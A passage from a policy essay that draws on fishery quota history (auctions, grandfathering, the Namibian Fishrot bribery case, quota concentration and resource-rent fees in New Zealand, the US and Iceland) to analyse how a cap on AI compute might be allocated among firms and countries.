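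The politics of allocating quotas are harder than the economics. Joseph Plesha, a lawyer for the large Alaskan processor Trident Seafoods, told a conference that if someone found a new fishery off a remote American island, the government should auction it, because the public owned the fish. For existing fisheries, he wanted boat owners and processors to get permanent rights, to compensate them for investments that the new system would devalue. Macinko replied that because the loss was temporary, the help should be too. *An International View on Correcting the Whimsies of US Fisheries Policy*, a reply to Bromley in *Choices*, agreed that a tax on resource rent distorts the economy less than most taxes do, but attributed the free allocation of quota to political reality. On that view, governments give away quota to win consent, which leaves open how long recipients should keep it.

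### Where governments tried auctions

Anderson and colleagues' four auction cases are Russia, Estonia, a few small Chilean fisheries, and Washington State's geoduck, a giant clam. In Russia and Estonia the results were unsatisfactory and the auctions stopped. Estonia auctioned only about a tenth of its quota and distributed the rest by catch history, so companies had to bid each year for part of their usual catch. Russia auctioned a larger share in the early 2000s, and its fishing companies complained that the payments were driving them into debt. The government went back to allocating quota by catch history.

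The Faroe Islands tried auctions more recently, in a system separate from the fishing days described earlier. From 2016 the government auctioned part of its quotas for mackerel, herring, blue whiting and Barents Sea cod. A 2017 law made auctions a regular part of the system. Boat owners fought the auctions, arguing that they favoured the companies with the most money and made it impossible to plan. After the 2019 election a new coalition abolished them.

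Washington's geoduck auctions have lasted. The state owns the seabed where the clams live and sold harvest rights from early on, so it didn't have to take them from an established fleet. This fits Plesha's island. Governments routinely auction oil leases and radio frequencies before anyone uses them, but mostly fail to auction fisheries where boats already operate. None of the fishery auctions ended because they harmed the fish.

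### Quotas for bribes

A third method lets officials decide who receives the first quotas. Anderson and colleagues say that Namibia and South Africa allocated fishing rights politically, and that this method invites people to compete for favours.

The best-known case of alleged bribery for quotas comes from Namibia. In November 2019 WikiLeaks published some 30,000 documents from Samherji, one of Iceland's largest fishing companies, leaked by Jóhannes Stefánsson, a former manager of its Namibian business. The "Fishrot" files appeared to show payments of more than $10 million to politicians and their associates in return for access to horse mackerel quotas. Some of the quotas had passed through a state fishing company that was supposed to use them for public benefit. The fisheries minister, Bernhard Esau, and the justice minister, Sacky Shanghala, resigned within days, and police arrested both.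 They and their co-accused deny the charges, which include corruption, fraud and money laundering. Disputes over lawyers, evidence and judges delayed the case, and more than five years after the arrests the Namibian court had not reached a verdict. Samherji denies bribery, though in 2021 it apologised for how it had run its business in Namibia. Prosecutors in Iceland opened their own investigation.

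In Chile, a 2013 act gave the industrial companies that already held quota renewable 20-year rights, mostly for free, and set aside only a small part for auction. Investigators later found that Corpesca, a large fishing company in the north, had been paying Senator Jaime Orpis while Congress considered fisheries legislation. In 2020 a court convicted Orpis of bribery and fraud and sentenced him to more than five years in prison. It also convicted the company. The act stayed in force. In 2025 Congress gave small-scale boats a larger share of several catches, while still debating a complete replacement for the law.

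Chile's case is a warning about grandfathering as well as about discretion. A formula based on catch records leaves officials few decisions that companies could bribe them over, but someone still has to choose the formula and decide how long the rights last, and in Chile those decisions were worth a great deal to the companies.

### Dividing a compute cap

The same choices would face a government that capped compute. Suppose three firms use 60, 30 and 10 units, and the government sets a cap of 80. The grandfathering formula that Bornstein and Bedi describe for carbon markets is

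Aᵢ = γ × Hᵢ,

where Hᵢ is the firm's past use and γ is the fraction it may keep. Here γ is 0.8, so the firms receive 48, 24 and 8 permits.

Now suppose the first firm learns of the plan and runs another 20 units before the baseline date. Recorded use becomes 80, 30 and 10, or 120 in total, so the first firm gets two-thirds of the cap, or 53.3 permits, and the others get 20 and 6.7. The others could protect themselves by also inflating their use by a third. The allocation would then return to 48, 24 and 8, and the three firms would have run 33 units of pointless computing in total.

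Suppose that each $1 million increase in the yearly price of a permit leads the first firm to use 5 fewer units of compute, the second 3 fewer and the third 2 fewer. At $2 million, they want 50, 24 and 6 units, a total of 80.

| First allocation | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Use after trading | Public receives per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathered on honest records | 48 | 24 | 8 | 50, 24, 6 | Nothing |
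| Grandfathered after firm 1 adds 20 units | 53.3 | 20 | 6.7 | 50, 24, 6 | Nothing |
| Auctioned | 50 | 24 | 6 | 50, 24, 6 | $160 million |

Once permits are traded, their initial allocation affects who gains money but not who uses them. Robert Hahn and Robert Stavins call this the independence property in their 2011 study of how allowance allocations affect cap-and-trade systems. It lets a legislature give permits to the groups whose support it needs to pass a law, without changing the cap or raising the cost of meeting it.

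The property holds only under certain conditions, and Hahn and Stavins examined when those conditions fail. Trading has to be cheap, no firm can be large enough to manipulate the price, and a firm's permits must not depend on its future behavior. A compute market could violate several of these conditions. If the first firm would gain $10 million a unit from keeping the third out of its market, it will not sell permits to the third at $2 million. Bornstein and Bedi's scheme gives companies more allowances as they run more computing, which directly rewards use. A start-up with no history would also have to borrow to buy every permit, so Anderson's point about the cost of capital would count against grandfathering.

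The value of the first firm's trick also depends on how long the permits last. The trick earned it 5.3 extra permits, worth about $10.7 million a year. If permits last forever and investors want a 10% return, that income is worth $107 million, and the firm could lose over $5 million on each of its 20 wasted units and still profit. If permits expire after two years, the trick earns about $21 million and is profitable only if the loss per unit is below about $1.1 million. A government could discourage the race by issuing short permits, using a baseline from before anyone discussed a cap, or auctioning the permits. It would still have to resist the usual argument for free permits, that companies will move abroad if they have to pay, which Bornstein and Bedi report from carbon markets.

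### What governments have already allocated

Governments have begun to ration chips and the electricity for them, though not under a general cap. The closest thing to national quotas was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits, while countries such as China and Russia could buy almost none. Each of the remaining countries, well over a hundred of them, got a cap equal to about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with the United States. Small orders did not count toward the cap, and approved data-centre companies had separate allowances.

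The cap was the same for nearly every country in the middle group, so it was not based on population or existing use. India would have had one chip for every 29,000 people and Iceland one for every eight. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. Officials said it would have stifled American innovation and insulted friendly countries by putting them in a second tier. Deals with individual countries took its place, which leave officials far more discretion than a published cap does. That month the US and the United Arab Emirates were discussing sales to the Emirates of up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, about thirty times the yearly rate under the basic cap.

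In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip and similar products to China case by case, on condition that the volume going to China stayed below half of what the seller supplied to American customers. This limit is relative, so it rises with American sales. If Americans bought a million H200s, Chinese companies could buy just under 500,000, and if Americans bought two million, Chinese companies could buy just under a million.

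Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they were using so much of its electricity. In 2022 it invited companies to compete for a small amount of new capacity, and officials judged the entries on energy efficiency and on what they would bring to the economy. In 2023 they chose Microsoft, Equinix, GDS, and a partnership of AirTrunk and ByteDance from more than 20 applicants, and gave the four winners a total of about 80 megawatts. A second round for at least 200 megawatts opened in December 2025. The criteria were public, unlike those for Namibia's allocations, but officials still used their judgment to weigh them, and existing data centres kept their capacity without competing.

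### The United States and China

Countries would have to divide an international cap among themselves before any government could grandfather or auction its own part. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had catalogued was in the United States and about 15% in China. If the two countries divided a joint cap by existing computing power, the United States would get about 83% and China 17%, whereas a division by population would give the United States about 19% and China 81%.

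Allocating robots, which Plan A would also cap, would be less contentious. China has about two million industrial robots at work and the United States about 400,000, so dividing a quota between them by existing stock would give the United States roughly 16%, and dividing it by population would give 19%.

A stock rule would also lead countries to race for a larger baseline, as fishers raced to build up catch history. If China and the United States expected the baseline year to be 2028, each would have an incentive to finish more data centres by then. A baseline in the past would prevent this, but it would base shares on a period when American export controls were holding down China's stock, and China would be unlikely to accept that as fair.

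Fishing nations have disagreed for years over how to divide the mackerel catch. Iceland caught almost no mackerel before 2006. Then the fish moved into its waters in large numbers, and within a few years its boats were taking more than 100,000 tonnes annually. Iceland demanded a share to match, but Norway, the European Union and the Faroe Islands, which had long catch histories, offered less. Although all of them had accepted the idea of a total limit, each side kept setting its own quota, and in most years since 2010 the quotas have added up to more than scientists advised.

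The two governments could allocate permits by existing stock at first and shift to population over ten years, which would cut the American share by about six points a year. Or they could allocate by population from the start and let countries trade. American companies would then have to buy about 64 of every 100 permits from China to keep their present share, and an American president would have to defend the payments.

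## Why did quota collect in fewer hands?

Once owners could sell or lease their quota, fewer people fished it and often fewer people owned it. Governments intended some of this, because most of these fisheries had too many boats. Concentration becomes a problem when one holder can set prices, push down crews' pay or keep competitors out. A compute permit market would face that problem from the start, because a few companies already own most AI compute.

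### How trading concentrates quota

The American surf clam fishery had many more boats than it needed before quotas arrived in 1990. Officials limited both the number of boats and their fishing time. McCay writes in *Initial Allocation of Individual Transferable Quotas* that by the mid-1980s a boat was lucky to get six hours of fishing every three weeks. That is about 104 hours a year, so one boat working 40 hours a week could have done the work of 20. Under quotas, an owner could put several boats' quota on one boat and stop paying to run the others.

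Trading tends to move quota to large companies, which often earn more per tonne because they spread repairs, insurance and office costs over a bigger catch. In New England, owners of the smallest boats were the most likely to stop fishing and lease out their quota, while owners of the largest could best afford to lease more.

Credit strengthens this advantage. Suppose quota costs $20,000 a tonne, and an owner who received 200 tonnes free can borrow up to half the value of everything he holds. His quota is worth $4 million, so he can borrow $2 million and buy another 100 tonnes. He can then borrow against those to buy 50 more, and so on, until he holds 400 tonnes and owes $4 million without putting in any cash. A newcomer who wants 200 tonnes has nothing to pledge except the quota he is buying, so he needs $2 million of his own. Borrowing is also risky, because a cut in the TAC reduces the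 borrower's income while his debt stays the same.

It gets harder for new fishermen to enter as low-cost owners bid up the price of quota. One fisherman in the Gulf of Mexico told Spiegel and colleagues that a person would need to catch about 50,000 pounds a year to earn $150,000. At $40 a pound, the quota for that catch would cost $2 million.

### What the figures show

Studies of concentration measure different things, and the American clam fisheries show why the choice of measure matters. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of each firm's percentage share. Three firms with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% have an HHI of 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800, and a single firm with the whole market has an HHI of 10,000. *Recommendations for Excessive-Share Limits in the Surfclam and Ocean Quahog Fisheries* (Mitchell, Peterson and Willig, 2011) reported the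 following figures to the American government's fisheries agency.

| What the index measures | Surf clams | Ocean quahogs |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of quota, 2009 | 1,167 | 993 |
| Harvesting, 2008 | 4,080 | 2,653 |
| Purchases by processors, 2003 | 2,068 | 3,431 |
| Purchases by processors, 2008 | 3,134 | 4,369 |

American competition officials at the time considered a market unconcentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index was below 1,500 and highly concentrated if it was above 2,500. By that standard, ownership of clam quota was unconcentrated, but the fishing was highly concentrated, because a few large companies leased quota from many small owners. The number of processing plants had also fallen, from 44 in 1979 to 12.

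NOAA Fisheries (2004) reports that congressional auditors found ownership of clam quota much more concentrated than the agency's data indicated. The auditors told the agency to find out on whose behalf banks held quota and who controlled its use.

In New England's cod and flounder fishery, the number of boats making trips fell by 37% in the five years after the sector programme began in 2010. It had already fallen by 14% in the three years before the programme and by 22% between 2009 and 2010, and catches had been declining since the 1980s, so quota trading explains only part of the drop. Crews also gathered in fewer ports. Six ports were home to 76% of them in 2012, and three were home to 84% by 2018.

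Outside investors bought into the same fishery. Blue Harvest, a company owned by the investment firm Bregal Partners, paid $25 million in 2020 for 12 boats and 27 permits. By 2022 it owned 12% of the permitted catch, and nobody knows how much more it leased. It went bankrupt in 2023 with more than 2,200 creditors, including fishermen, shipyards and towns.

Iceland's ten largest fishing companies held about two-thirds of the country's quota in late 2021, up from just over half a year earlier. Much of the increase came from a very large catch limit for capelin, a small fish whose quota belongs to a few big companies. Concentration can therefore rise without anyone selling quota, when large companies' quota becomes more valuable. New Zealand's deepwater fishing was concentrated from the start because the government divided the main deepwater species among nine companies in 1983, three years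 before the national quota scheme.

### Less waste or more power?

The number of boats in the clam fishery fell mostly because owners stopped paying for idle ones, and such a fall does not show that anyone has gained power.

An owner could raise the price of fish only by holding back quota, so that less fish reached the market. Nobody could respond by creating more quota, because the government fixes the total. But the owner would lose the income from the quota he held back, so this is profitable only if he owns a lot of quota and customers have few alternatives. Mitchell and colleagues found no evidence that owners of clam quota were doing this. The fleet was not catching the full TAC, and quota became very cheap once it was clear that some would go unused. It would not have been so cheap if owners had been holding it back to raise its price.

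Evidence of power over crews is easier to find. Within seven years of the clam programme's start, the number of crew jobs fell from about 600 to about 250. Some of the lost jobs had existed only because there were surplus boats, but the remaining crews often had to help pay for leased quota. Suppose a boat lands $100,000 of clams and the crew receives 40%. If the owner first deducts $50,000 for the lease, the crew's pay falls from $40,000 to $20,000 for the same work. McCay reports that hired captains did not feel free to speak at the meetings where the scheme was designed, because owners were already cutting jobs.

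An owner could also use quota against competitors. A processor that controlled most of the clam quota could withhold clams from other processors. It might lose money at first but gain if they closed. Mitchell and colleagues considered this a real possibility and wanted any limit on holdings to leave enough independent supply for at least three efficient processors.

### Fishing someone else's quota

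The most disputed case of leasing is the halibut fishery off British Columbia, where people who do not fish can own quota and lease it out. *Young Fishers Good Luck* (The Tyee, 2024) cites research by Danielle Edwards, which found that fishermen who ran boats they owned caught 90% of the halibut in 1991. By 2016 they caught 15%, and investors and corporate interests owned 43% of the quota.

In *The elephant in the room*, Pinkerton and Edwards (2009) found that owners who leased out their quota kept about 70% of the value of the catch, leaving 30% to cover the skipper, the crew and the boat. They also argued that leasing did not necessarily move quota to the fishermen with the lowest costs, because boats that had received quota free could outbid those that had not.

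In an invented example, two boats each land $300,000 of halibut a year. Each spends $75,000 on its trips, including crew, and $40,000 on fixed costs such as insurance and the boat loan. The first owner received free quota for $200,000 of the catch and leases the rest, while the second leases all of it. If leasing quota costs 70% of the catch's value, the first owner makes $115,000 and the second loses $25,000, although they fish equally well. The second breaks even only if the lease price falls to about 62%. The first can pay up to 75% for extra quota, because his free quota already covers his fixed costs.

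Free quota still costs its owner the income he could earn by leasing it out. The first owner could sell his boat and lease out his quota for $140,000, which is more than he makes by fishing. If enough owners did that, there would be more quota to lease and the price would fall. The lease price stays at 70% in this example only if many owners treat their own quota as free or would rather fish than collect rent. Both are plausible among people who have fished all their lives.

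Turris (2010), in *A rejoinder to E. Pinkerton et al., the elephant in the room*, disputed many of the claims, particularly that "armchair fishermen" were leasing out 79% of the halibut catch limit. Turris also argued that quotas, combined with close monitoring of catches, bring fishermen's incentives closer to managers' aims. In *Ignoring market failure in quota leasing?* (2010), Pinkerton and Edwards replied that Turris had played down leasing, which was unregulated and sometimes unrecorded. Davidson (2010), in *The cost-benefit ledger of quota leasing*, reported that an association of active halibut fishermen also rejected Turris's figures for what leasing cost them.

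The 79% figure is hard to check because of unrecorded leases. The disagreement is mainly about how much leasing there was and how much harm it did, and Edwards's later figures support the view that working owners fared worse. Those figures do not show harm to the fish. Leased quota counts against the same total limit, so leasing can hurt fishermen even where the fish stock is well managed.

### Caps on ownership

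The usual remedy is to limit how much quota one person may hold, and American law forbids anyone to acquire an "excessive share". The clam programme started without a limit. In 2015, the fisheries agency concluded that this broke the law, and in 2022, 32 years after the programme began, officials limited each owner to 35% of the surf clam quota and 40% of the quahog quota. Each owner may also hold no more than 65% of the surf clam tags and 70% of the quahog tags in a year, including leased ones. No owner had ever exceeded these limits, so they restrict only future growth. Some in the industry had asked for a limit of 95%, arguing that clam owners could not raise prices even if they held nearly all the quota.

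The size of a holding depends on who counts as one owner and whether leased quota is included. The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *Atlantic Surfclam and Ocean Quahog Excessive Shares Amendment* (2019) calculated holdings in several ways from the same 2016 and 2017 records. The largest surf clam holding was 28% counting only quota share, and 49% after adding leased tags and treating companies with a shared officer as one owner. For quahogs, the figure rose from 22% to 41%.

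Owners have found legal ways around such limits. In the Gulf of Mexico, officials set the cap at the size of the largest initial holding, which was about 6% for red snapper. A later review of the Gulf programmes found that the largest producers nearly always landed more than the cap on shares would have allowed, because they leased additional quota.

Iceland limits each company to 12% of the total quota by value, but for years it counted two companies as one owner only if one held a majority stake in the other. When the capelin catch limit rose in 2021, the fishing company Brim went over 12% and sold capelin quota to its largest shareholder. In Denmark, the national auditor criticised the fisheries ministry in 2017 for not properly checking whether owners were within the limits, and the prime minister gave responsibility for fisheries to another minister.

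New England's limit is 15.5% of the total across all species in the programme, with no separate limit for any one species. Blue Harvest's 12% was therefore legal. The 15.5% figure came from the consulting firm that Mitchell and colleagues worked for, and independent reviewers said in 2014 that the research behind it did "not meet standards of economic research".

### Rules about who fishes

Alaska went further and tried to keep halibut quota with people who fish. Most quota there cannot be leased, and its owner generally has to be on board during fishing. There are exceptions for large boats that process their catch at sea, widows and widowers, sick owners and people on military service. Owners who hired skippers before the programme began may still do so, which works much like leasing. Spiegel and colleagues also heard of owners who ride along while others do the fishing. Even so, they judged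 that this programme did more to keep fishing communities involved than the other three they studied.

These rules make the fishery less profitable. In *Efficiency Costs of Social Objectives in Tradable Permit Programs*, Kroetz, Sanchirico and Lew (2015) compared Alaskan quota with and without trading restrictions. They estimated that the restrictions reduced resource rent by 25% in the halibut fishery and 9% in the sablefish fishery. Whether that loss is too much depends on how highly people value a fleet of small boats run by their owners. Most fisheries with such rules have no comparable estimate to inform that judgment.

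### Who owns AI compute

Five American companies, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google alone has about 25%, equal to around 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together own just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and compute they rent abroad.

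If Meta has about 10% and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle split the rest of the five companies' share evenly, the HHI for chip ownership is about 1,200, close to the figure for surf clam quota in 2009. As with the clams, this figure measures concentration incompletely. The companies that train the leading models often don't own the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest developers used in December 2025.

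| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | Share of the five developers' total | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 28% | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 26% | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 19% | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 16% | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 10% | SpaceX |

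Some of these estimates are rough, and the figure for Google DeepMind could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. The HHI for the five developers is about 2,200. American officials have used a stricter standard since 2023, which calls anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. The 2,200 estimate somewhat overstates concentration because it leaves out smaller developers, including all the Chinese ones.

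The five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to uses such as recommendation systems and smaller developers' models. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an illustrative calculation in which the two start with 20% of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the total each year, and use about 80% within five years.

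### Would a permit market concentrate it further?

Concentration is already rising without permits, and a fixed cap could make it harder to reverse. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, mostly because cloud companies bought new chips and rented them out. Under a fixed cap, a developer could grow like that only if existing holders sold or leased their permits.

Owners of compute permits would also have this credit advantage. Companies already borrow against data centres, but chips lose value as better ones appear. A lasting permit under a tight cap might gain value, which would make it better collateral. Companies that received free permits could then borrow against them to buy more, like the quota owner with 200 tonnes.

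One cause of consolidation in fisheries would be weaker under a cap on AI compute. Clam quota owners sold or leased their quota because a few boats could catch the whole allowed harvest, whereas few AI companies have much compute to spare. But a large developer that earns more from each chip could still outbid a small one.

A growing cap would make entry easier. If the number of permits grew fourfold in a year, a company that held 40% and bought none of the new ones would fall to 10%. Plan A's auctions would let newcomers bid for the new permits, but the highest bidders would often be the largest companies. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) concludes that under such a scheme a narrow group would still own the compute and only the proceeds would be spread widely.

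### Could one company shut out the others?

A company can shut out its rivals if it holds so many permits that nobody else can train a competitive model. If there are T permits in total and a competitive model needs m of them, a company that holds more than T − m leaves too few for anyone else. Its share has to exceed

1 − m ÷ T.

Suppose the cap is 10²⁸ FLOP a year. If training a competitive model takes 10²⁷ FLOP, one company would have to hold more than 90% of the permits to keep everyone else out. If it takes 4 × 10²⁷, just over 60% is enough. So as training runs get larger, a company needs a smaller share of the permits to have a monopoly.

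The clam fishery offers little reassurance about this because owners there had more quota than they could use, whereas companies under a compute cap that worked would want more permits than there were. Shutting others out might also be less expensive than in a fishery. A processor that holds back clam quota loses the income from those clams, while an AI company could use the extra permits to train more of its own models. A rule that owners must use their permits or lose them would not stop the company from shutting others out this way.

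A company that owns chips can also refuse to rent them. Google rents compute to Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's. If chip owners held the permits, Google would decide whether a competitor could use permits that Google could use itself.

Prices are not the only reason to stop quota from collecting in a few hands. Bornstein and Bedi worry that a few companies could gain unchecked power over the rest of society if they were the first to build AI as capable as people. But officials can watch five companies more easily than five hundred, so someone who wants a compute cap mainly for safety may accept some concentration. Fisheries regulators face a milder version of this choice because no clam company could become powerful enough to threaten the government.

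### What an ownership cap would have to count

In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. Those chips would count towards SpaceX's limit under a cap on ownership and towards Anthropic's under a cap on use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented compute to the cloud company that provides it. That method assigns almost no compute to OpenAI, which probably used more than any other developer at the end of 2025.

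Compute regulators could follow the clam rules and use two caps, one on lasting permits and one on everything a company owns or rents in a year. Mitchell and colleagues suggested a looser limit for short-term holdings, 40–60% instead of 30%, because a company that controls quota for one season cannot shut others out for long. That reasoning is weaker for AI, because a company that controlled most of the compute for one year might build a model that others could not catch up with.

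Officials would also have to decide which companies to count together. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic. If any investment made two companies count as one, Google's share of the compute in the table would rise from 26% to 45%, and Anthropic's compute would count towards Amazon's total as well. If only majority ownership counted, as in Iceland, a company could take minority stakes in several developers and still stay under the cap.

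Other arrangements would be harder to classify. Investors sometimes own a data centre together through a joint company. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's models for their own customers. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not control the machines, and counting that computing would raise its total by around 25%. A cap meant to limit who can train the most powerful models might leave this computing out, while one meant to limit market power would probably include it.

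## Who kept the money the quotas were worth?

A catch limit makes the right to fish valuable. In most quota fisheries, the people who received that right for free kept most of its value, and later owners had to buy the right from them. Governments that tried to collect some of the value for the public have usually received a small part.

### How scarcity becomes a price

In a competitive lease market, the price of quota settles at the profit on the last tonne anyone catches. Suppose four boats can each catch up to 400 tonnes but earn different profits per tonne before paying for quota.

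| | Profit per tonne | Catch if the TAC is 1,000 tonnes | Catch if the TAC is 1,300 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat A | $3,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Boat B | $2,500 | 400 | 400 |
| Boat C | $2,000 | 200 | 400 |
| Boat D | $1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Lease price per tonne | | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Value of the year's quota | | $2 million | $1.3 million |

With a TAC of 1,000 tonnes, the owner of boat C has quota for only half of what he could catch, so he will pay up to $2,000 for another tonne of quota. The owners of A and B have to match that price but needn't exceed it. They keep $1,000 and $500 a tonne because they fish more cheaply, and the quota's owners get $2,000 a tonne, or $2 million in all. If the TAC rises to 1,300 tonnes, the price falls to the $1,000 a tonne that boat D's owner will pay. The fleet lands more fish, but the year's quota is worth $700,000 less.

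A lasting share is worth the lease income that buyers expect from it:

share price = L ÷ (r − g),

where L is the lease income over the coming year, r is the return that buyers want, and g is how fast they expect lease income to grow. If L is $2,000, r is 10% and g is 2%, the share that yields one tonne costs $25,000. If buyers expected lease income to shrink by 2% a year, they would pay about $16,700.

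New Zealand's quota market roughly follows this logic. Newell and colleagues studied 15 years of trades in 33 species and more than 150 markets, and found that quota prices responded sensibly to fish prices, fishing costs and interest rates. Prices for the same quota also varied less from trade to trade as the market matured. *Asset Pricing in Created Markets* (Newell, Papps and Sanchirico, 2007) found that shares cost more when buyers faced less risk, or expected fish prices to rise or fishing costs to fall.

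### What happens to the price when quota is insecure

The formula assumes that the owner keeps the share forever. Grainger and Costello (2011), in *The Value of Secure Property Rights*, allowed for the chance that a government might cancel it. If θ is the chance of losing the quota in any year, and lease income is steady, then

lease price ÷ share price = (r + θ) ÷ (1 + r).

When r is 5% and there is no risk of losing the quota, the ratio of yearly lease price to share price is 4.8%, so a share costs 21 times its yearly lease price. The ratios in their data were typically nearer 15%, so a share cost less than seven times its lease price. This implies that buyers saw about an 11% chance of losing the quota each year.

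The estimate depends heavily on r. If buyers wanted a 10% return, the same ratio would imply a chance of only 6.5%. Fishermen who borrow at high rates, or who worry about the fish stock, might easily want that much.

The comparison between countries avoids some of this difficulty. New Zealand treats quota as a permanent asset, while under American law it is a permit that the government can revoke at any time without compensation. A red snapper fisherman in the Gulf of Mexico told Grainger and Costello that "we don't really own anything", and banks were generally unwilling to lend against American quota. Some New Zealand quota is also less secure in practice, because the fish migrate into other countries' waters or poachers take them. Grainger and Costello found that more secure quota sold for more relative to its lease price.

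An insecure right therefore gives its first owner a smaller windfall. It also gives owners less reason to leave fish in the sea for later years, so a government that shortens or weakens quota rights to limit the windfall may also weaken owners' support for low catch limits.

### The first holders' windfall

Suppose the owner in the example received a share worth 200 tonnes a year for nothing. At $25,000 a tonne, he can sell it for $5 million. The buyer gets $400,000 of lease value in the first year, 8% of the price, and expects that to grow by 2% a year. His total expected return is about 10%, the same as he could have earned elsewhere. The first owner has therefore collected the future rent in advance, leaving the buyer an ordinary return for taking on the risk.

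Newell and colleagues calculated that New Zealand's quota was worth about NZ$3 billion. That averages about NZ$2 million for each of the roughly 1,400 owners in a typical year, although a few large companies held much of it. The government had also given out more quota in some inshore fisheries than the stocks could sustain, and it spent NZ$45 million buying back 15,000 tonnes, or NZ$3,000 a tonne.

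Quota owners earned part of the NZ$3 billion themselves. Quota prices rose more for stocks where the government had cut catches heavily, and Newell and colleagues attribute the larger rise to the fleet becoming more profitable as boats left. Some of that gain came from owners' decisions about boats and gear, and some came from the cap, which the government had set.

The windfall is hard to recover once quota has changed hands. If the government in the example introduced a fee of $500 a tonne, rising by 2% a year, the share price would fall to $18,750. The new owner would bear the whole $1.25 million loss, and none of it would fall on the man who sold for $5 million. The economist Gordon Tullock called this problem the transitional gains trap in 1975. People who bought a privilege at full price make no windfall from it, but they will fight hard to keep it.

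### Fees in New Zealand and the United States

New Zealand charged quota owners a resource rental from the start. Under the 1986 law, they paid a yearly sum per tonne of quota, which the government planned to raise as fishing became more profitable. Owners objected. In 1990 the government made them bear the risk of future cuts in the total allowable catch, and for the next few years it used the rentals to compensate them for cuts. It abolished rentals in 1994 and replaced them with levies to recover the cost of managing and researching the fisheries.

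Those levies have typically raised a few tens of millions of New Zealand dollars a year. At a 10% return, NZ$3 billion of quota would earn NZ$300 million a year, so the public has been getting roughly a tenth of the rent and spending it on services for the fishery.

American law allows even less. The government must charge a fee to recover the costs of managing, monitoring and enforcing its individual quota programmes, but the fee can't exceed 3% of the value of the fish when they come ashore. In British Columbia's halibut fishery, owners who leased out their quota kept about 70% of the landed value. If rent were that high in an American fishery, the maximum fee would collect about 4% of it. The regional councils that design the programmes may also auction quota or charge royalties, but none has done so regularly.

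The Pacific countries that sell tuna fishing days collect far more, about 30% of the value of the catch in Kiribati's case. They kept the right to fish and rented it out, an advantage that New Zealand and the United States gave up.

### Iceland's fishing fee

Iceland gave its quota away too, but it has spent more than 20 years trying to get some of the rent back. Parliament passed a fishing fee in 2002 and owners began paying in 2004. The fee started at 6% of a rough measure of fishing profit and was due by law to rise to 9.5%.

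After the banking collapse, a left-wing government passed a much larger fee in 2012, including a special charge on estimated resource rent. A centre-right coalition won the election the next spring and cut the fee that summer, although about 35,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, had signed a petition against the cut. A 2018 law then set the fee at 33% of the estimated profit from fishing each species.

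The estimate is difficult because many Icelandic companies own both boats and processing plants, and the price a boat gets from its own company's plant need not match the open market. For example, a boat might catch cod at a cost of 300 krónur a kilo and sell it to the company's plant for 400, when the same fish would fetch 550 at auction.

| | Using the company's internal price | Using the auction price |
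|---|---|---|
| Price per kilo | 400 krónur | 550 krónur |
| Profit per kilo | 100 krónur | 250 krónur |
| Fee at 33% | 33 krónur | 82.5 krónur |
| Fee as a share of the profit at auction prices | 13% | 33% |

In 2025 a new government, led by the Social Democrat Kristrún Frostadóttir, proposed to calculate profits from market prices, using Icelandic auction prices for cod and haddock and Norwegian prices for species such as mackerel and herring. The rate would stay at 33%, but the government expected revenue to nearly double from about 10 billion krónur (around $80 million) a year.

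The opposition parties drew out the debate on the bill for weeks, making it one of the longest in the parliament's history. In July the Speaker ended the debate with a rule last used in 1959, and the government's majority then passed the bill.

### The industry's case against fees

Boat owners argue that fees reduce investment, and Anderson, Arnason and Libecap's point that poorer companies pay more to borrow supports them. But the effect depends on the type of fee. In the example with four boats and a TAC of 1,300 tonnes, a flat fee of $1,500 a tonne would stop boat D from fishing and leave 100 tonnes uncaught. A fee of a third of each boat's profit would leave every boat fishing, although it would also take a third of the gain from any improvement an owner made and reward accounting that makes profits look smaller.

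Icelandic companies also warned in 2025 that higher fees would move processing abroad, pointing to Norway, which exports much of its fish unprocessed. In August that year, the company Vinnslustöðin announced that it would close a fish plant in the Westman Islands and blamed the fees. One closure is weak evidence, since wages and other costs had also been rising. A company owes the new fee wherever it processes its fish, so the fee doesn't directly favour foreign plants. But the old method did favour companies with their own plants, because a low internal price reduced their fee. Removing that advantage could well cost some processing jobs, although it was never clear why the public should subsidize those jobs by charging companies less for its fish.

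The strongest argument against a fee concerns buyers. Much of Iceland's quota has changed hands since 1984, and a fee that ignores what owners paid treats a company that borrowed to buy quota like one that got it free. A government can soften this by announcing the fee years ahead or phasing it in, but it can't avoid the problem entirely, because the price of quota falls by the full expected fee as soon as buyers believe the fee is coming.

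### Free compute permits

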